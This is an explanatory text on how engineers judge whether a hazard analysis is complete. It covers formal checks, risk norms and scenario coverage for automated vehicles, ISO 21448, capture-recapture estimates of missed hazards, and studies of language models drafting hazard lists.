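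Tokeneer, a real system of this kind, shows how errors can survive a formal approach. The US National Security Agency commissioned it as a model of good practice, and the software firm Praxis built it to control entry to a secure area. Praxis wrote a formal specification of about 120 pages, argued informally that it was secure, and used SPARK to verify the code. In his lecture slides *How to Prevent Disasters* (2010), Daniel Jackson reports five defects later found in the code, along with problems in the requirements. His group translated parts of the design into Alloy, a language with a tool that automatically searches for counterexamples. They found one error in the security property and another in the specification for unlocking the door, which failed to check a timer if the user withdrew their entry token after a timeout.

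Jackson's group also studied the software of a centre that treats patients with proton beams. At the top level, the safety requirement for the treatment room is that opening the door must put a block in front of the beam. Lower down, the software also recorded the event in a log, and if the logging failed, the software abandoned the safety action. (The centre had a separate hardware safety system as well.) An analyst who described only doors, beams and blocks would have had no word for a log. This is a good argument for repeating the hazard analysis at each level, as OHA and SHARCS both require, because the log and the danger it created both first appeared at the lower level.

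### Safety goals without malfunctions

These methods work best when people can agree on a simple rule, such as keeping two trains out of the same block. The function "drive safely from A to B" has no such rule. If an automated car passes one metre from a cyclist, or brakes for a plastic bag that might have been a child, engineers may disagree about whether it has malfunctioned. Every journey carries some risk, so "safely" has to mean "safely enough", and engineers cannot determine what is safe enough from a list of guidewords.

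Warg and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, therefore propose setting safety goals without first listing malfunctions. The developers start with classes of consequence, such as slight injury and death, and set a maximum frequency for each. These limits form the *risk norm*. The developers then divide everything that could go wrong on the road into *incident types*, which must be exclusive and exhaustive, so that every incident belongs to exactly one type. Each type gets its own maximum frequency, and keeping incidents of that type below it becomes a safety goal.

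The frequencies have to add up. For every class of consequence j,

Σₖ pⱼₖ fₖ ≤ Fⱼ

where fₖ is the maximum frequency of incident type k, pⱼₖ is the share of those incidents that lead to consequence j, and Fⱼ is the limit in the risk norm.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the norm allows at most 2 deaths per billion kilometres, and the developers choose four incident types. They classify each incident by the first thing the car hits, so a crash in which the car hits a pedestrian and then a wall counts once.

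| Incident type | Maximum per billion km | Share that kill someone | Deaths per billion km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a person below 15 km/h | 20 | 1% | 0.20 |
| Hits a person at 15 km/h or more | 4 | 25% | 1.00 |
| Hits a vehicle or object | 50 | 1% | 0.50 |
| Harms someone in any other way | 5 | 10% | 0.50 |

The total is 2.2 deaths, which breaks the norm. Lowering the second maximum from 4 to 3 reduces the total to 1.95. The developers would also have to check the limits for injuries in the same way.

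The safety goals are now complete by construction. Every harmful incident falls under one of them, and if the car meets all four, the deaths stay within the norm. This holds whether the cause is a broken sensor, a badly trained network or a design that does what its makers intended, so nobody has to decide what counts as a malfunction. But it depends on the shares in the third column. If the car's faster collisions happen at 60 km/h rather than 20, more than a quarter of them may be fatal, and the car could meet every goal and still break the norm.

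The last row makes the list exhaustive, but it is also the weak point. It covers a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine, a passenger trapped in a burning car, and anything else nobody has thought of. But an engineer can't work out what to build or test from "harms someone in any other way". The 10 per cent share is a guess about incidents that nobody has described. The developers would also find it hard to show that they had met the goal. To be 95 per cent confident, from driving alone, that the rate was below 5 incidents per billion kilometres, they would need to drive about 600 million kilometres without an incident.

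The method lets developers split the last row when they learn of a new hazard. For example, they could give "delays an emergency vehicle" its own maximum and subtract it from the last row's maximum. The four goals would become five and would still be complete. But someone has to think of the hazard first, or the fire department has to report it. The risk norm sets how much harm is allowed, and developers need the other methods, or experience on the road, to find out where that harm would come from.

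### The dispute over a door interlock

In October 2010, Daniel Jackson started a discussion titled "software hazard analysis not useful?" on a University of York safety mailing list. According to Ladkin, Jackson had used formal analysis to discover that the hazard analysis in an example from Leveson's book was incomplete. Jan Sanders then tried OHA on the same example and found features that Jackson's analysis had also missed.

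Ladkin is not a neutral source, because he invented OHA, Sanders had built software tools for his methods, and he tells the story to recommend the approach. He also doesn't describe what Sanders found. Jackson's slides, from a lecture a few weeks later, give more of Jackson's side. They include what is probably the same example and cite Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) as a place to find the problem, but they do not criticise her analysis. The slides date the book to 2010, so Jackson may have been using a draft.

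The problem is to design an interlock for a door with a dangerous power source behind it. A sensor detects whether the door is closed, and a controller switches off the power when somebody opens it. Jackson's requirement is that nobody touches the source while it is live. He writes down his assumptions about the door, the sensor, the switch and the people, adds a specification for the controller, and uses Alloy to check whether the requirement follows.

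Alloy found a counterexample at once, because the model did not include the initial conditions that the power was off and the source covered. Jackson added both conditions and ran the search again. This time Alloy found a case in which somebody opened the door and touched the source before the controller had cut the power. Jackson then added the assumption that nobody touches the source within one step of opening the door, and the search found no more counterexamples.

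The second repair deserves more suspicion than the first because it removes a hazard from the model by assuming people are slower than the controller. That may be true of a real cabinet, especially if the source is well back from the door, but somebody has to measure it. An assessor who saw only the final result would not know the hazard had ever appeared.

The vocabulary also has limits. It has events for opening and closing the door, touching the source, and switching the power on and off, but none for tampering with the sensor. One of Jackson's slides quotes a man who, with his brother, used to defeat the door interlock on an early microwave oven their family was testing at home so that they could blow up eggs. The model assumes that opening the door always changes the sensor's reading, so it cannot represent what the brothers did.

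Jackson lists reasons why a clean result might be misleading, including a false assumption, a missing event or interaction, a badly expressed requirement, a search that was too small, and a fault in the tool. He also suggests a simpler design in which the door works the switch directly. Without a sensor or a controller, the safety argument depends on fewer parts and assumptions, and the analyst has a smaller vocabulary to get right.

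The lesson for OHA depends on whether Jackson's vocabulary could express the features that Sanders found and Jackson missed. If it could, Jackson's analysis failed by its own standard, which is possible but unlikely after an automatic search of many cases. If it could not, Sanders probably did better because he began with more words, and a third analyst with a still richer vocabulary might have found features that Sanders missed.

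## Checking that the operating environment is fully described

The brothers who defeated the microwave's interlock were part of the oven's surroundings, so a list of everything the oven does would not have included them. *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Harper and Caleb-Solly, 2021) gives the example of a robot waiter. Its functions might be to take orders, carry drinks, set them down and collect glasses. A team could apply every guideword to every function and identify drinks that are late, spilled or delivered to the wrong table, but still miss a hole in the café floor, children who aren't ordering anything, or a guide dog.

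Harper and Caleb-Solly call the robot's dealings with these "non-mission interactions", which design engineers often overlook. The oversight usually does little harm, because a person supervises the machine or the engineers have restricted its surroundings, for example by putting a factory robot behind a fence. But an autonomous robot in a café works unsupervised in unrestricted surroundings.

The team could add "avoid obstacles" to the function list, which would cover the children. That function fits the hole less well, because a hole is not an object in the robot's way. It also may not fully cover the dog, which could get up after the robot has stopped beside it. The team has to know what is in the café before it can tell which failures to ask about.

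### Writing and checking an ODD

Vehicle developers describe the surroundings mainly through the operational design domain (ODD). ISO (2022) includes in the ODD both conditions outside the vehicle and conditions of the vehicle itself, such as its speed and what its sensors can perceive. The ODD of a small driverless shuttle might be a fixed three-kilometre route, between 7 am and 7 pm, at up to 25 km/h, in any weather except snow and fog. A fully automated car, at Level 5, has an unlimited ODD, so its developers have no stated limits to check against. For a chatbot, developers can use Khlaaf's categories for a similar purpose.

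An ODD sets limits but does not list everything inside them. The shuttle's ODD excludes snow and fog but not bonfire smoke, so the shuttle may drive through smoke even if its designers never considered it. A mattress lying on the route is also inside the ODD.

To check their tests against an ODD, engineers can divide it into dimensions and give each one a range or a set of values. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses dimensions such as speed, road friction, lighting, what blocks the view, and the type of pedestrian or cyclist. If each of these five has four values, there are 1,024 combinations. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as dimensions are added, but 16 well-chosen scenarios can cover every pair of values from different dimensions, and 64 can cover every set of three. The paper also links each scenario to the malfunctions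 it tests, so an auditor can trace one to the other.

Engineers can then calculate how much of the list they have tested. *WM-Cov* (2026) does this for single categories and for pairs, because driving failures often come from a combination of context and behaviour. For a single dimension,

coverage = categories tested ÷ categories listed

Testers who have covered three of four listed lighting conditions score 75 per cent. If low sun is then added to the list, the score falls to 60 per cent, although the tests are the same. A team can also raise its score by leaving untested conditions off the list. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) measures coverage as the share of a scenario space that engineers have verified, which likewise depends on the dimensions they chose for that space. A high score is therefore good evidence that the tests cover the described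 conditions, but no evidence that the description includes all the conditions found on the road.

### One scenario at three levels

In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) distinguish three levels at which engineers state a scenario. Their example is a car following a truck. *Functional* scenarios are written in words, so that experts can discuss them in a hazard analysis. *Logical* scenarios replace the words with ranges of numbers, which engineers need for technical requirements. *Concrete* scenarios replace each range with a single value, so that a tester can run them.

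| Level | The scenario |
|---|---|
| Functional | A car follows a truck in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve |
| Logical | Lane width 3.5 to 3.75 m; curve radius 500 to 1,500 m; car and truck each 0 to 200 m along the lane, with the truck ahead |
| Concrete | Lane width 3.6 m; curve radius 800 m; car at 50 m; truck at 80 m |

The condition that the truck is ahead replaces the word "follows". Menzel and colleagues kept the number of parameters small, and note that a fuller version could include the truck's dimensions, weight and engine power. Turning the concrete scenario into a test also requires adding the expected behaviour, such as keeping a certain distance from the truck.

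A logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, so testers usually divide each parameter's range into steps. Ten values for each of the four parameters give 10,000 concrete scenarios, but with ten parameters there would be ten billion, which encourages testers to use coarser steps.

Any such division leaves gaps, as Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues explain in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020). Suppose testers vary the time gap between the vehicles in steps of 0.2 seconds. At 30 metres per second, each step is 6 metres, so they might test distances of 12 and 18 metres but not 15. If the car copes with both, they will probably assume it copes with every distance in between. That assumption is reasonable for brakes, whose performance changes smoothly, but poor for a learned detector, because a slight change in the image can change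 its output. At 15 metres, the truck's white doors might fill the image in a way that makes the detector classify them as sky.

According to *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), Mori and colleagues showed that a grid of steps can miss scenarios more critical than any it includes. Testers can instead choose values by how often they occur on real roads, but Neurohr and colleagues warn that this can leave out rare but dangerous combinations.

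### What the ranges leave out

A description can leave out some of the danger before anyone chooses the steps. UN Regulation 157, the international rules for approving automated lane-keeping systems, describes three types of motorway scenario with a few numbers each. In a cut-in, another vehicle moves into the lane ahead. In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one. In the third type, the vehicle ahead brakes. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, tested how much these simplifications matter.

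They took 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 cases of braking from drone footage of German motorways. They simulated each one with ten time gaps, from 2 seconds down to 0.2, and with four computer models of a careful driver. They ran the scenarios once with the movements in the footage and again with those movements reduced to parameters. A run failed if the vehicles collided or came within a second of colliding, or if avoiding a collision would have required very hard braking.

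In the braking scenarios, the parameters modelled on the regulation generally did poorly, mainly because runs that had failed with the real movements now passed. Averaging could explain this. Suppose a truck brakes at 6 metres per second squared for one second and at 1 for the next four. Its average is 2, and a truck that brakes steadily at 2 for five seconds loses the same amount of speed. But the first truck loses most of its speed at the start, so after five seconds it is 10 metres further back than the second would be, and closer to the car behind.

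Simplifying can also exaggerate danger. When the researchers assumed that a vehicle changes lanes instantly, many harmless cut-ins became failures because the car behind had less time to react. In cut-outs, combining the same assumption with constant speeds hid nearly all the failures of two of the driver models. So no single simplification reliably errs on the side of caution, and de Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require developers to justify their parameters.

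*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) points out that testers could find every dangerous case within the ranges of a logical scenario and still miss one that the original description includes. For example, "a car follows a truck" includes a truck with a ladder sticking out behind it, but none of the ranges describes a ladder. An assessor can find such omissions by comparing the ranges with the original sentence.

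### The four areas of ISO 21448

A car could hit the ladder even if it meets its specification and every part works. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers such cases. It defines a hazard much as ISO 26262 does, but replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" behaviour. A car that rolls through stop signs as programmed can therefore present a hazard under ISO 21448.

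A gap in the specification or a technical limit can have no effect until the vehicle encounters a *triggering condition*. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The weakness is the system's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever in the scene makes the sign look like a vehicle.

The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, which Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann describe in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024).

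| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers try to move scenarios out of the hazardous areas. If they find through analysis that low sun blinds the shuttle's camera, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. If they then add a radar, or forbid driving at those hours, it can move to area 1. Testing also reduces area 3. Engineers can vary a scenario's parameters systematically or at random, and any dangerous case they discover moves to area 2.

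The search continues after release, because the standard requires developers to monitor vehicles in use. Reichenbächer and colleagues mention recorders that capture emergency reactions, unexpected takeovers by the driver, and stops made because the car cannot complete its trip. Such a recorder could capture a robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine and cannot continue. It might record nothing if the car passed dangerously close to a cyclist it had not detected, because the car would not have reacted.

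Nobody can measure area 3 directly. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of ways to generate scenarios, finds that the standard provides no method for determining the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. The standard instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, and developers have to support their conclusion about unknown scenarios with statistical testing. The number of scenarios in an area also doesn't measure its risk, because one common scenario can injure more people than a thousand rare ones. Most of the risk could therefore remain after a team has eliminated most of the scenarios in area 3.

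Analysts can look for triggering conditions by starting from known weaknesses or from the conditions where the vehicle will drive. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, used STPA to look for them. They started from the hazard of a driverless car getting too close to a pedestrian, and listed two behaviours that could cause it: failing to stop for a pedestrian in its lane, and turning towards one nearby. They warn that analysts who miss a dangerous behaviour at this step also miss every cause and triggering condition they would have derived from it. Their own list seems to have this problem, since it omits a stationary car setting off while somebody is crossing in front of it.

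The current edition of ISO 21448, published in June 2022, extended an earlier version to all levels of automation and added the requirements for vehicles in use. Its replacement was a working draft in July 2026, according to ISO's project entry, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*.

### Starting from the surroundings

Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA), which Harper and colleagues introduced in 2014, starts from the things a robot might encounter, whether or not they relate to its job. Its guidewords describe features of the environment instead of failures. For each kind of feature, analysts ask how the robot might interact with it and whether that could be dangerous, then record the answers in a table.

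The researchers wanted guidewords that would cover any environment. An open environment has no boundary, so they started from the robot's boundary and classified each feature by the image it would make on the robot's sensors. For example, an object can be classified as "point-like" or "line-like".

In the café, "line-like" might make an analyst think of the guide dog's lead. Suppose the dog is lying a little way from its owner, and the robot detects them as two separate obstacles. It drives between them, catches the lead and pulls the owner over. An FHA of the robot's mission functions would probably miss this hazard, because the robot avoids both obstacles and delivers the drink on time.

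There is little evidence that ESHA works. Its developers tried it on search-and-rescue robots and on a robot that guides elderly people, and later in workshops, including one at the European Robotics Forum in 2020. Harper and Caleb-Solly describe the comments as generally positive but anecdotal. Most participants were robotics researchers and students, not safety practitioners. Participants also noticed that the number of combinations could make the method impractical. The 2021 paper gives no count of the hazards participants found and no comparison with FHA.

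Harper and Caleb-Solly also acknowledge that they have no proof that their guidewords are complete. They designed the guidewords mainly around vision, so an analyst might overlook a clean glass door, which a camera barely detects. To make the method more rigorous, they plan to base it on a formal classification of everything that can exist or happen. They expect to complete the most abstract level, with categories such as objects and events, but think gaps may appear when they apply the classification to a particular field. For example, a road designer can combine junctions, bends and straight sections in endless ways, so even with a complete list of these parts, a catalogue of possible roads may never be finished.

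They aim for a complete set of categories rather than a complete list of things, which is another form of relative completeness. British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and a developer who relies on this has to show that a competent engineer could not reasonably have been expected to find more. A complete set of categories would help the developer show that the team had considered every category, even if it had not thought of every object. It would also help people choose training data, since a robot that has never seen a dog's lead in training may not recognise one in a café.

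### Arguing that the description is complete

Developers who want to use such work in a safety case have to connect it to a claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for the safety cases of autonomous systems with learned components. The templates divide broad claims into narrower ones until evidence can support each claim directly. One of the claims about hazard analysis is that it identifies all relevant scenarios. For a vehicle, this claim divides naturally into two:

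1. The ODD description includes everything about the surroundings that could matter.
2. The team has found every hazard that can arise within that description.

In the templates, a "side claim" has to justify each such division, here by showing that the two parts together are enough. They are not enough if the vehicle can operate outside its ODD. ISO gives the example of a driver who turns on a motorway system in a town, where it fails to react to a stop sign. The argument therefore also has to cover what happens when the vehicle is outside its ODD.

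A team can support the second claim with a fixed vocabulary, as the railway engineers did with trains and blocks. The first claim is about the vocabulary itself, so checking hazards against that vocabulary cannot support it.

Starting from a published classification of driving conditions makes a team less likely to forget a whole category, such as lighting, but the classification was not written for this particular route. Recordings from the route are better evidence. If engineers film the shuttle's three kilometres for a year and everything they see fits the description, they have some reason to trust the description. Neurohr and colleagues point out that such data can reveal only what somebody chose to record, with sensors accurate enough to capture it, and that the recording locations must be representative of the ODD. For example, a team that records vehicles and pedestrians but discards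 everything else will not find the mattress in its data.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend looking for *defeaters*, reasons a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, such as a photograph of a loose horse on a route whose description doesn't mention animals. An undercutting defeater gives reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false, such as learning that the engineers filmed only in July. A safety case that records a serious search for both, preferably by people who did not write the ODD, is more convincing than one that only reports high coverage.

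Any claim that the description is complete also needs to include a date. Neurohr and colleagues note that a complete set of scenarios can become incomplete between the time engineers draw it up and the time the vehicle is on the road, because of new kinds of vehicle, new traffic laws, or changes in how people drive around automated cars.

Developers can make the first claim easier to support by changing the operating environment. If the shuttle runs on a fenced campus, its operator can inspect the route each morning, keep horses out and remove a mattress. The description can then be both short and accurate. A robotaxi company cannot clear or fence a city, so it needs a vehicle that responds safely to things the description leaves out.

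## Estimating how many hazards were missed

Engineers can estimate how many hazards are missing from a list, even if nobody can prove that the list is complete. One way is to have two teams analyse the same system separately and then compare their lists. If each list contains most of the other, the teams have probably found most of the hazards, but if the lists have little in common, many more probably remain.

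### Capture and recapture

Biologists count fish in a similar way, using a method called capture-recapture. They catch some, tag them and put them back. If half of the next catch has tags, they conclude that they tagged about half the fish in the lake.

For hazards, the first team's list plays the part of the tagged fish and the second team's list is the next catch. Suppose the teams find N₁ and N₂ hazards, with N₁₂ in common. The first team has then found a share N₁₂/N₂ of the second team's hazards. If it has found the same share of all the hazards, the estimated total is

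N = N₁ × N₂ ÷ N₁₂

If two teams list 20 and 30 hazards, with 15 in common, the estimated total is 40. The teams have found 35 different hazards between them, so about five are missing.

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006), a British defence study, applied the formula to two contractors competing to supply equipment for a military land platform. Both worked from the same user requirement and safety standard. An independent safety auditor compared their hazard lists halfway through the assessment phase. A second auditor, who had not seen the first one's results, compared them again at the end.

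| | Midpoint, with optional features | Midpoint, without them | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 40 | 33 | 41 |
| In common | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 83.6 | 67.5 | 46.9 |

The project later dropped the optional features, so the middle column is fairer to compare with the final figures. On that basis, the contractors had found about 67 and 49 per cent of the estimated total at the midpoint, and 85 and 87.5 per cent at the end. Caseley and colleagues suggest the lists improved as the work progressed.

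The rise to 85 per cent probably reflects changes in what the auditors counted as well as better searching. The final estimate is about 47 hazards, but the contractors had already listed 56 different ones by the midpoint. They may have designed some hazards out or merged some entries, or the second auditor may have been more willing to treat two entries as the same.

The comparison was useful even without the estimate. One contractor had listed excessive vibration but not inadequate ventilation, and the other had done the reverse. The Ministry of Defence told the winning contractor about some of its possible omissions. The auditors' matches also showed that the contractors disagreed about severity. The contractors gave the same rating to 23 of the 35 shared hazards, but for two hazards one contractor chose "negligible" and the other chose "catastrophic". Some of these differences had good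 explanations, such as one design using more toxic materials.

### Hazards that both teams miss

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Real hazards vary a great deal. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which 50 are obvious and 50 obscure, and each team has a 90 per cent chance of finding any obvious hazard and a 10 per cent chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each team finds

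50 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1 = 50 hazards

and the number in common is

50 × 0.9² + 50 × 0.1² = 41

The estimated total is 50 × 50 ÷ 41, or about 61. The teams have found 59 different hazards, so they would conclude that they had missed two, when they have actually missed 41.

A shared function statement can cause the same error. If two teams both work from "detect pedestrians and report their positions", neither is likely to list a robotaxi blocking a fire engine. Their lists could be identical, and the formula would then give an estimate of zero missed hazards. The defence contractors worked from the same requirement, so the study could not measure how many hazards they both missed because of its wording.

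An assessor could give the teams different function statements, for example one about the car's movement in traffic and one about its perception software. This would probably uncover more hazards but make the estimate too high. Two lists of 30 hazards with only three in common give an estimated total of 300, but the overlap may be small only because the teams looked in different places. A small overlap is still a good reason to keep looking, while a large one is much weaker evidence that the search is finished, especially if the teams had the same training, method and documents.

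### Matching entries at different levels

Someone has to decide which entries describe the same hazard before using the formula. The defence auditors found many of these decisions easy. They treated "exposure to excessive noise" and "high audible noise level" as equivalent, although the second could also cover an enemy hearing the equipment.

They had the most trouble when the contractors had written at different levels of abstraction. One contractor listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate electronic manuals, while the other wrote "human error". An auditor could reasonably count this as one match, three, or something in between, and the estimate depends on that choice. In the invented example below, two teams each list 20 hazards, with ten in common, before the auditor considers these entries.

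| Auditor's decision | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the three entries into one match | 21 | 21 | 11 | 40.1 | 9.1 |
| Split "human error" into three matches | 23 | 23 | 13 | 40.7 | 7.7 |
| Match only one of the three | 23 | 21 | 11 | 43.9 | 10.9 |
| Match none of them | 23 | 21 | 10 | 48.3 | 14.3 |

One decision about wording almost doubles the number of hazards that appear to be missing.

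Teams that write in general terms will also seem more thorough. In the lane-centring study, 113 malfunctions led to only five hazards for the whole vehicle. Two teams might easily agree on all five hazards but on only half of the malfunctions. If both teams wrote only "the car harms someone", they would agree completely. An estimate of missed hazards is therefore hard to interpret unless the teams agree on a level of detail and the assessor reports it.

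### Measuring against a known list

Capture-recapture is necessary because nobody knows the true number of hazards. Researchers can avoid the problem if they have another list to check against.

In Finland in 1985, Suokas compared several methods of identifying hazards, including HAZOP. Caseley and colleagues describe the three measures that Suokas used:

- *reliability*, the share of all the hazards in the experiment that one person or team found;
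- *coverage*, the share that a method found of the hazards it is designed to look for;
- *validity*, the share of the hazards in accident reports that a method found.

HAZOP had 89 per cent coverage and 71 per cent validity. Its reliability reached 100 per cent in only one of three studies, and fell as low as 50 per cent when Suokas also counted the events and permanent conditions that could lead to accidents. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

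Validity is the most informative of the three because the accident reports do not depend on what the analysts thought of. Coverage makes a method look better because it leaves out hazards that the method was never meant to find. An FHA restricted to malfunctions could have perfect coverage and still miss the hazard of a car rolling through a stop sign as programmed. However, accident reports are also incomplete, and few exist for a new kind of system.

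Two controlled experiments, one with 18 students and one with 82 professionals, used a benchmark prepared in advance. Participants reviewed written use cases and looked for events that these left out, such as the bank refusing a customer's card at an online shop. Some used a method based on HAZOP guidewords, and others reviewed the text without one. In both experiments, the guidewords helped people find more events but slowed them down.

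Even so, average completeness ranged from only 0.15 to 0.26, so by the end participants had still missed, on average, most of the events they could have found. These figures should not be applied directly to safety teams, who may work for months and look for hazards rather than every possible event. But they are a reason for caution about the 85 per cent in the defence study, which is a share of an estimated total, not a known one.

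### Comparisons that only count items

Many comparisons of methods have no benchmark, so researchers count what each method produces. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students, in three groups of seven, derive software safety requirements using STPA, FMEA and fault trees. Each group used all three methods, applying each to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or a collision warning system for aircraft.

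| Method | Average "recall" | Average coverage of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.63 | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 0.40 | 88 minutes |

"Recall" here means the number of requirements from one method divided by the number from all three, so the three figures add up to 1. It normally means the share of a known set that somebody finds. The students using STPA wrote about 44 per cent of all the requirements in the experiment, which may not be 44 per cent of the requirements that the systems needed. A hazard that all three groups missed would not change any of these figures.

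The coverage column is more useful because it counts types of requirement, such as those about missing inputs or wrong outputs, so a group could not raise its coverage by writing the same kind of requirement many times. However, the total includes only types that at least one method produced. The researchers also took part of their classification from a book by Leveson, who developed STPA, and this may have favoured STPA.

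They concluded that STPA was the most effective method but the least efficient, because it took the longest. Dividing each method's share by its time gives a different ranking. Students using STPA produced slightly more requirements per minute than those using FMEA, and considerably more than those using fault trees. These rates don't measure whether the requirements were worth having.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found much less difference. One researcher had already applied STPA to a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. A second then applied FMEA to the same system without reviewing the first one's results. The two methods gave similar results and took about the same time. But because only one person applied each method, differences between the two people could have hidden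 a difference between the methods.

Sulaman and colleagues note that people involved in developing STPA carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA, so this study is a useful counterweight to the many favourable reports on STPA. It also shows how uncertain it can be to match entries. The first researcher listed the hazards that both methods had found, and the second then found another match that the first had missed.

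### The chance that the next encounter is new

Developers who record vehicles on the road can use another estimate, which needs no second team. It relies on how often each kind of event has occurred. The mathematician I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, and statisticians call it the Good-Turing estimate:

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ f₁ ÷ n

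Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

Suppose a robotaxi fleet records 2,000 unusual encounters, and engineers sort them into 300 kinds, such as "animal on the road" or "object falling from a vehicle". If 60 of those kinds appear only once, the chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a new kind is about 60/2,000, or 3 per cent.

If we removed one of the 2,000 recordings at random and treated it as the next encounter, it would be new to the engineers only if its kind did not appear in the other 1,999. That is true of 60 recordings, or 3%. The remaining 1,999 represent the road almost as well as all 2,000, so the chance that the next real encounter is of a new kind should also be 3%.

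Engineers can use this method to estimate the probability of meeting the unknown scenarios of ISO 21448 if they also record which encounters were dangerous. If the car behaved dangerously in five of the 60 encounters that were the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next encounter will be both new and dangerous is about 5/2,000, or 0.25 per cent, though this figure is rough because it rests on only five cases. The method doesn't give the number of unknown kinds, because a 3 per cent chance of meeting a new kind could come from ten fairly rare kinds or from thousands of extremely rare ones.

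The estimate also depends on how the engineers word their categories. If they divide "animal on the road" by species, weather and time of day, many more kinds will have occurred only once. With 400 such kinds, the same recordings would give a 20 per cent chance of something new. If they used only "object", "person" and "vehicle", the estimate would probably be zero. Engineers should base the categories on how the car needs to respond. A dog and a deer can share a category if the right response to both is the same.

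The estimate is also reliable only if future encounters resemble past ones and the recordings are independent. If 50 cars pass the same roadworks, they add 50 recordings but very little new information, so the estimate will be too low. An estimate based only on summer driving can't predict encounters in snow. The estimate also doesn't cover objects that the car failed to detect and so never recorded.

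### Language models as hazard analysts

A language model can write a hazard list in minutes, so it looks like a cheap substitute for a second team. Several studies have compared such lists with experts' work.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same diagram of pipes and instruments and a standard prompt, then compared their HAZOP worksheets with one that experts had prepared. The models' worksheets scored above 86 per cent on a measure of similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19 to 37 per cent of the models' scenarios were valid. The safeguards the models suggested varied little and were mostly procedures for people to follow.

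Invalid entries would inflate a capture-recapture estimate. Suppose engineers list 40 hazards, a model lists 60, and 20 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 120. If an expert then rejects 30 of the model's entries, none of which are on the engineers' list, the estimate falls to 60. The engineers would therefore have to check the model's list before using the formula, which takes up some of the time they had hoped to save.

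The models also leave out important details. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on car industry risk assessments, all concerning a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. Given a description of the traffic situation, the models were very good at naming the people at risk but poor at describing how the danger would arise. None scored above 0.2 out of 1 when their descriptions of this were compared with the experts'. They often omitted bends, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and the surrounding traffic.

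Some of these omissions may be due to information the models weren't given. In one published example, the experts wrote that the car was going downhill and that the vehicle ahead was 33 metres away. The model left out both facts, but the scenario printed beside its answer includes only the distance. The experts evidently knew about the slope from another source.

The models also rated the risks badly. Asking them to reason step by step raised the share of relevant cases in which they wrongly decided that a hazard needed no safety integrity level from 15 to 41 per cent. Wu and colleagues kept the malfunction and the vehicle-level hazard the same throughout, so their results don't show whether a model would find more hazards from a differently worded function.

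An older study by Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, comes closest to testing that question. They asked ChatGPT to find unsafe control actions for an emergency braking system and an electricity management system. They drew each system at three levels of detail and asked about every command in every diagram. Across the two systems, the simplest diagrams had five commands, the middle ones 19 and the most detailed 30.

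The level of detail made no statistically significant difference to the number of correct answers per command, but with only five commands at the simplest level, the test could easily have missed a real difference. If the number per command is about the same at every level, the most detailed diagrams would give a list roughly six times as long as the simplest ones, before anyone removes duplicates. More detail would then lengthen the list mainly by adding questions, as extra rows do in an FHA grid.

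Qi and colleagues also compared ChatGPT's answers with published analyses by experts. When they gave ChatGPT a single brief request, it found some unsafe actions the experts had missed, but not all of those the experts had found. When engineers checked its answers at each step and asked further questions, the combined list included everything on the experts' list and more. The engineers did much more work with the second method, so at least part of the improvement was due to them.

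When the researchers spelled out the parts of an unsafe control action in the prompt, a larger share of ChatGPT's answers was correct, but it gave 1.5 fewer correct answers per command than with a general prompt. A team using a model to look for missing hazards might therefore do better with the general prompt, though it will have more wrong answers to discard.

In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams gave ChatGPT only the type of product, such as "window blinds", so that it would consider more kinds of failure than a particular model of blind might suggest. Product safety professionals thought the answers were better as brainstorming than as guidance, which they found too generic. The broad prompts may have both helped the brainstorming and made the guidance more generic.

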